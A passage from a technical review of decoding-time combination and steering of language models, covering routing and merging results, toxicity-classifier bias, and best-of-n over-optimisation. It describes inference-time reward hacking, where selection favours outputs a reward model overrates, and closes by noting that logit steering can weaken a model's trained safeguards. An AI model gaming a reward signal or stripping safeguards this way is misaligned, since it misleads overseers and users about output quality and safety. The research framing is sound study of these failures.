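At 1.5 billion parameters, they combined a general, a mathematics and a coding version of Qwen2.5. At 0.5 billion, they combined two general versions and a coding version. The table gives average scores in per cent, over eight benchmarks for the larger models and seven for the smaller ones. The last row, calculated from the models' separate scores, shows the average that would result from using the best of the three models on each benchmark.

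| System | 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 40.98 | 31.41 |
| Best merge | 38.55 | 30.58 |
| Best request router | 48.29 | 30.58 |
| Best earlier method for mixing outputs | 47.80 | 32.90 |
| DLLG | 49.63 | 33.75 |
| Best model for each benchmark | 49.78 | 35.03 |

DLLG beat the other combination methods at both sizes, but by small margins. At the larger size, it averaged 1.34 points more than the best router, almost entirely because it scored about six points higher on two of the eight benchmarks, Code-R1 (programming) and BBH (varied reasoning tasks). On the other six, the differences were between −2.0 and +0.6. When a simple network replaced the small language model as the gate, the average fell to 48.16, slightly below the best router.

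The Code-R1 result is the best evidence that the models complemented one another. DLLG solved 20.0% of the problems, while the best single model solved 15.3%. However, a router reached 18.3% by choosing one model for each problem, so only part of the improvement requires mixing models within an answer.

All these models are small, and Li and colleagues used only part of several benchmarks to save computation. On GSM8K, for example, they tested the first 128 problems, so each problem changes the score by 0.8 points. They also didn't compare DLLG with a single larger model that uses the same computation. At the larger size, DLLG runs three 1.5-billion-parameter models and the gate for every token, about 5 billion parameters in all.

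### Why the two studies rank routing differently

Routing beat averaging in Lotfi and colleagues' experiments, while mixing outputs beat routing in Li and colleagues'. The two studies use different kinds of routing and mixing. Lotfi and colleagues' router adjusts the adapters as the text develops, but their averages use the same weights for every input. Li and colleagues' routers choose one model before the answer begins, while DLLG adjusts its mixing weights at every token.

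In both studies, the best method that isn't given the task uses mixing weights that change with the text and were trained on the kinds of task in the test. This seems to matter more than whether the method combines model weights or outputs. Neither study tests this directly, because Lotfi and colleagues didn't try averaging outputs with input-dependent weights, and Li and colleagues didn't try input-dependent merging.

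Variable weights may also explain why DLLG can add logits successfully although Lotfi and colleagues found that averaging probabilities works better. Suppose a poorly matched model gives a wrong token 9,000 times the probability of the right one. At a weight of 1, the model multiplies the odds against the right token by 9,000, but at a weight of 0.1 it multiplies them by only about 2.5. Unlike fixed equal weights, a gate can therefore limit this effect by giving a poorly matched model a low weight.

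Merging did badly in both studies, especially in Li and colleagues', where even the best merge scored below the general model alone. Their specialists were complete models from separate training runs, and the weights may have differed too much for averaging to work. Lotfi and colleagues' adapters shared one frozen model and started from the same initial values. The measures also differ, since Lotfi and colleagues report loss on reference answers and Li and colleagues report the accuracy of generated answers.

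Knowing the task was hard to beat in these studies. It gave the lowest loss on the Flan tasks. Using the best model for each benchmark would have scored slightly above DLLG at both sizes, and the same was true of FusionRoute. An operator who knows the type of request in advance, for example because customers choose "refunds" from a menu, may need only a rule that picks the right model. Learned mixing is more useful when requests arrive unlabelled or when one answer needs several skills.

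### What each approach costs and requires

The table compares the four main approaches. Adapter routing falls between merging and a mixture-of-experts layer. It runs one model per token and stores one model plus the adapters, but it requires access to the model's weights, and the adapters must all be made for that model.

| | Mixing outputs | Merging weights | Request routing | Mixture-of-experts layer |
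|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes per token | One per model, or one in total if the program samples from an average by picking a model at random | One | One, plus one run of the router per request | One, through only some of the sub-networks |
| Memory | Every model, with its stored results for the prefix | One model | Every model in the pool, unless outside providers run them | Every sub-network, including inactive ones |
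| Access needed | Next-token probabilities; for DLLG, hidden activations too | All weights | Text only | All weights |
| Compatibility | Any architecture, but different vocabularies need conversion | Same architecture and usually the same starting model | Any models | Sub-networks must fit the same layers and usually train together |
| Training needed | None for fixed weights; a gate for learned ones | None after fine-tuning, though most methods need validation data to choose settings | A router, trained on judged or checked answers | Gate and sub-networks, usually together |
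| Adjustable per request | Yes, and even between tokens | No, a new balance needs a new merge | Yes, by changing the threshold or naming a model, if the service allows it | Usually no; FlexOlmo lets an operator leave out chosen sub-networks |

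## How well the control holds under pressure

Changing the steering strength between requests is useful only if the output changes accordingly. In most tests it does, within a limited range that depends on the task.

### Too little and too much steering

An and colleagues' method, SWAI, suits such a test because its strength depends on the size of the bonus it gives to typical tokens. The bonus goes to the top-ranked half of the base model's 100 most likely tokens. Restricting it to those 100 serves the same purpose as a plausibility cut-off. A bonus of 1.5 makes the favoured half about 4.5 times (e<sup>1.5</sup>) as likely relative to the rest.

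In the reading-level test, the model rewrote news articles for elementary, intermediate or advanced readers. With a bonus of 1.0, 64.7% of the texts hit the target level. The share rose to 84.5% at 1.5, then fell at 2.0 and 2.5. The smallest bonus left most word choices to the base model. The larger ones pushed it towards words that were typical of the level but didn't fit the sentence. This made the texts less coherent, so their level was harder to recognise.

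The token rankings determine the direction of the control. When An and colleagues aimed for elementary texts but used the ranking for advanced ones, accuracy on the elementary level fell from 91.7% to 9.5%.

The table compares SWAI at a bonus of 1.5 with three other methods. The first three columns give accuracy in per cent. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| Method | Reading level | Politeness | Toxicity | Toxicity, F1 |
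|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1 | 56.7 | 50.3 | 0.010 |
| GeDi | 39.0 | 22.1 | 52.6 | 0.461 |
| DExperts | 35.1 | 68.8 | 76.9 | 0.585 |
| SWAI | 84.5 | 77.2 | 78.3 | 0.552 |

SWAI had a large lead only on reading level, and the DExperts result there looks odd. Averaged over the three levels, DExperts had a precision of 33.3% and a recall of 11.7%, exactly what would result if every test text had the same target level. On politeness, SWAI beat DExperts but wrote less fluent text, with a perplexity of 25.9 against 15.6. On toxicity, DExperts had the higher F1. Prompting was a weak competitor because the model had not been instruction-tuned. SWAI's 84.5% is the best of four settings on the same task, so it probably overstates SWAI's performance slightly.

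With other methods, performance also peaks and then falls as steering gets stronger, but the peak comes at different strengths. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) steers Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs the same layers several times, away from a weaker state of itself. At a strength of 0.8, the model lost 8 points on GSM8K and 10 on HumanEval, and at 1.0 it lost 20 and 22. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) steers image and video generators with the difference between an aligned model and its base. Every metric rose to a broad peak and then fell as the strength increased, and rewards based on human preferences peaked at strengths between 2 and 4. These strengths aren't on a common scale, so a developer has to find the right range again for each method, model and goal.

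### Grading a steered model with a relative of its guide

A strength sweep can overstate control when the same classifier is used for both steering and measurement. Suppose 1,000 replies include 100 toxic ones, and a classifier flags 90 of these along with 10 harmless ones. If steering with this classifier removes every reply it flags, the measured toxicity rate falls to zero, even though 10 toxic replies remain and 10 harmless ones are gone. A second classifier trained on similar data tends to make similar mistakes, so measuring with it would also give a near-perfect result.

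*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested a model with 1.4 billion parameters. It used one classifier to filter outputs and a different one, Perspective, to grade them, although both were trained on online comments. On harmless prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic fell from 44% to 25% with PPLM and to 5% with the output filter. Combining both methods with filtered training data reduced it to 1%.

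Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity, but after strong detoxification, they judged most of the texts that Perspective rated as very likely toxic to be harmless. For the model with the most strictly filtered training data, 30.2% of the texts scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further might therefore remove harmless text about gay people without making the model less toxic.

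Perspective's results also differed from the raters' on prompts in African-American English. Perspective flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 72% of these prompts, compared with 59% of prompts in white-aligned English. The raters found almost no difference between the dialects, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10. They judged only 100 texts for each model and dialect, so they could have missed a small difference.

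*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested whether steering makes GPT-2 Medium worse at predicting harmless tweets by or about minorities. PPLM raised perplexity 2.1-fold on tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3-fold on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English. Increasing GeDi's strength raised that ratio to almost 400.

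Part of the damage may come from the change of genre, because the guides were trained on comments and tested on tweets. But that doesn't explain why the damage was so much greater for one dialect than the other. Crowdworkers also saw the gap in generated text. They judged GeDi's continuations more on-topic than GPT-2's only half as often for prompts in African-American English as for prompts in the other dialect.

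Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mark it as toxic, and many toxic comments target minorities, so identity words become associated with toxicity. Any guide trained on such labels can learn these associations. DExperts trained its pair on such comments, so it probably has the same weakness, but neither study tested this.

Loss and perplexity can also miss such harm. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts at least a share ε of a model's texts, it can raise the loss per token by at most −log(ε)/n for a text of n tokens. With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, that is only 0.023, so a filter that rejected nearly every text about women could still pass a test based on loss.

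Evaluations from 2026 have only partly fixed these problems:

- *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) still counts a text as toxic when Perspective scores it above 50%.
- *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) includes statements about people with disabilities, a group absent from its detoxification data. This tests whether toxicity falls for a new group, but not whether harmless text about that group suffers.
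- *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) compares rewritten texts by human preference, and warns that classifiers, labels and human judgements may all be biased.
- *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to what Xu and colleagues asked for. It breaks down unwanted refusals by identity group and checks its automatic judge against people, but it studies prompted rewriting instead of steered decoding.

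SWAI's rankings still associate women and Black people with toxicity. The 50 tokens most typical of toxic text include "her", "black", "woman" and "women". When the target is non-toxic text, these tokens will rarely receive the bonus, so the method makes them less likely relative to words that do. "Him" and "man" are also on the list, so the association may partly reflect that toxic text is often about people. An and colleagues don't test how the method affects harmless text about women or Black people.

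Three people also checked the reading levels. They recognised the intended level 71% of the time on average, while accuracy was 84.5% when judged by GPT-4o and 85.2% when judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. The human figures are all multiples of 1/17, which suggests about 17 texts per level. Readers can notice the control, but the two automatic judges may both overstate it, even though they agree with each other.

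### When a higher score means a worse answer

A guide's errors matter more as the steering gets stronger. Suppose half of the ticket office's draft replies are rude, 49% are polite letters with the correct refund, and 1% are gushing apologies that leave out the refund amount. The reward model scores these 0, 1 and 2, but their true quality is 0, 1 and 0. The table gives the average result when the office generates n drafts and sends the one with the highest score.

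| Drafts | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.51 | 0.98 | 1.15 | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| Average true quality | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.08 |

At first the extra drafts help, because at least one is likely to be a good letter. With many drafts, one is almost sure to be an apology, and the reward model picks it every time. Raising λ too far in decoding-time realignment had the same effect, because the apology became more likely than the polite letter.

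Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under conditions that best-of-n meets, average true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses exactly once. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the errors to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and notes that reward models tend to favour certain formatting whether or not the content is right.

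The decline also appears in real models. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues used a general reward model to select answers to GSM8K problems. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers' scores kept rising, but their accuracy rose at first and then fell. In *Best-of-Tails* (2026), Hsu, Lei and Chen found the same reversal with up to 1,024 candidates per question. They tested three language models and four reward models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. These results are good evidence because a program can check the answers, so measuring their true quality doesn't require another reward model.

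Khalaf and colleagues tested open-ended instructions, where quality is harder to establish. They used a large reward model's scores as the measure of true quality and trained much smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, in some runs with 25% of the labels corrupted. As the pressure increased, true quality often rose and then fell. In some runs the small reward model was wrong throughout, so it was best not to use it.

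These experiments choose among finished responses. A guide that steers individual tokens also has to score unfinished text, which adds errors. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, found that reward hacking also occurred with methods that steer during decoding. This fits Khanov and colleagues' earlier finding that the reward itself fell when ARGS used too large a weight.

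### Remedies for over-optimisation

The simplest remedy is to use the setting at which true quality peaks. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune finds this setting using a sample of responses that a more reliable judge has also scored. In a simulation where the reward model was wrong about the top 5% of responses, a tuned, softer selection rule gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n when there were around 50 or more candidates. HedgeTune needs the more reliable judge only once, for calibration, but the best setting may differ for a new kind of request.

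Another approach, from Huang and colleagues, limits the weight of high-scoring responses by making weight grow roughly in proportion to score instead of exponentially. In the ticket office, an apology would then count at most twice as much as a good letter, so good letters would still make up 96% of the replies however strong the setting. They prove that quality under their method doesn't deteriorate as the number of candidates grows, but also that no method can fully avoid the loss caused by a bad reward model. The unavoidable loss is larger when the reward model's error is larger and when the base model writes good responses more rarely.

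Caution is a disadvantage when the reward model correctly identifies a rare, excellent answer. Hsu and colleagues found that the cautious rule stopped improving early. Their method, Best-of-Tails, uses the top scores for each prompt to adjust how cautious it is. It moves towards the cautious rule if many responses score close to the maximum, and towards the exponential rule if high scores are rare. It reached higher accuracy than the cautious rule without the later collapse. With fewer than 50 candidates, however, its estimate of the top scores can be very noisy.

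Wang and colleagues cap the reward. If every reward lies between 0 and B, steering with a KL penalty of strength β can't make any response more than e<sup>B/β</sup> times as likely as before. They prove that the best rewards within this range take only two values, B for responses above a quality threshold set separately for each prompt, and 0 for those below it.

In one example, a base model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2. Steering with those values and β = 1 raises the neutral answer's probability to only 23%. Using rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises it to 69%. The cap limits the damage from an overrated response, but if the reward model scores a bad response above the threshold, the method still makes that response more likely.

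*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* presents a method that, like Hu and colleagues' method, intervenes only where the base model is uncertain. The paper reports greater robustness to reward hacking.

Adding a safety classifier before the reward model doesn't solve the problem, because even rare classifier errors can lead to frequent unsafe outputs when there are many candidates. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study systems that discard candidate responses a classifier considers unsafe and return the one the reward model scores highest among the rest. Suppose 1% of all responses are unsafe, pass the classifier, and score higher than every safe response. The system then returns an unsafe response 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 99% of the time with 500.

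Keeping the output distribution close to that of the responses that pass the filter limits this effect. Wachi and colleagues measure closeness with a number C, which is 1 if selection changes nothing and grows as it concentrates on fewer responses. If a share κ of the passing responses is unsafe, selection can raise that share by at most

$$\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

With κ = 0.01 and C = 2, the unsafe share can't exceed about 11%, no matter how many candidates the system generates. That is still eleven times the original rate, and the limit doesn't correct the errors the classifier has already made.

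These remedies leave open how a developer would notice the problem. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that a system needs evidence of quality independent of the score it optimises, whether the optimisation changes weights, prompts or the choice of outputs. For a steered model, that means having people judge its outputs or testing it on questions with checkable answers, at the steering strength the system will use.

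### Long answers and unfamiliar prompts

Small changes at each token compound over a long answer. Before rescaling, a bonus of 1.5 on each of 20 tokens makes the whole run e<sup>30</sup>, or about ten trillion, times as likely. The combination can therefore produce a prefix that neither the base model nor the guide would have produced alone. Both must then predict from text unlike their training data, and their errors can affect the next step.

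The evidence on how often this happens is mixed, and length alone doesn't make token-level combination fail. Yun and colleagues' broken words, such as the split "Sofia", are a clear case. But when they combined Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which split words almost identically, at every token, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.0% on MATH500 and fell on GSM8K. Combining InternLM3 and Qwen2.5 with UniTE lowered MATH500 accuracy to 59.6%, but adding EXAONE-3.5 raised it to 76.0%, slightly above the best single model.

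Style control seems to hold in moderately long texts. An and colleagues also gave the model one or two opening sentences and let it continue, with limits of 650 to 1,000 tokens depending on the reading level. Llama-3.1-8B hit the intended level 78.1% of the time, compared with 84.5% when it rewrote an existing article. The continuations had more room to drift from the subject, but the judge scored only the reading level, so the result is weak evidence of whether they stayed coherent.

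Guides are less dependable on difficult or unfamiliar reasoning problems. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used learned verifiers to choose which partial solutions to continue. This beat generating complete solutions independently when there were few samples, but the advantage had eroded by 16 samples. The decline was worse on harder problems and on problems unlike the verifiers' training data, where developers would most want a guide's help. When a verifier wrongly rejects a promising partial solution, the search loses every correct answer that would have followed from it.

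Agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions and reacts to the results, remain largely untested. An, Yun and their colleagues grade a single response in all their experiments. Wachi and colleagues' theory extends to sequences of actions, but only when the system generates complete sequences independently and then picks one. Steering an agent at every step changes its actions and therefore the results it reacts to, so its errors can change the situation as well as the text.

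### Control belongs to whoever runs the decoder

Steering tokens requires access to logits, but Hsu and colleagues note that developers can often use commercial models only as black boxes. Those developers can only choose among finished responses. A company that hosts a model can steer every request, and its customers may be unable to remove the steering or see how strong it is.

Decoding-time control also leaves the base model's weights unchanged. Information about the takeovers that Merchant and Levy suppressed was still in Gemma's parameters, and the model could generate their names again once the program stopped adjusting its logits. This helps a customer who later wants a different tone, but it is a serious limit for a developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the steering.

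The same arithmetic can weaken a model's trained safeguards, and An and colleagues warn that methods that need only logits and no training make misuse easier. A company that releases a model's weights can't rely on decoding-time steering to keep the model safe, because each user decides whether to run the guide, how strongly, and in which direction.
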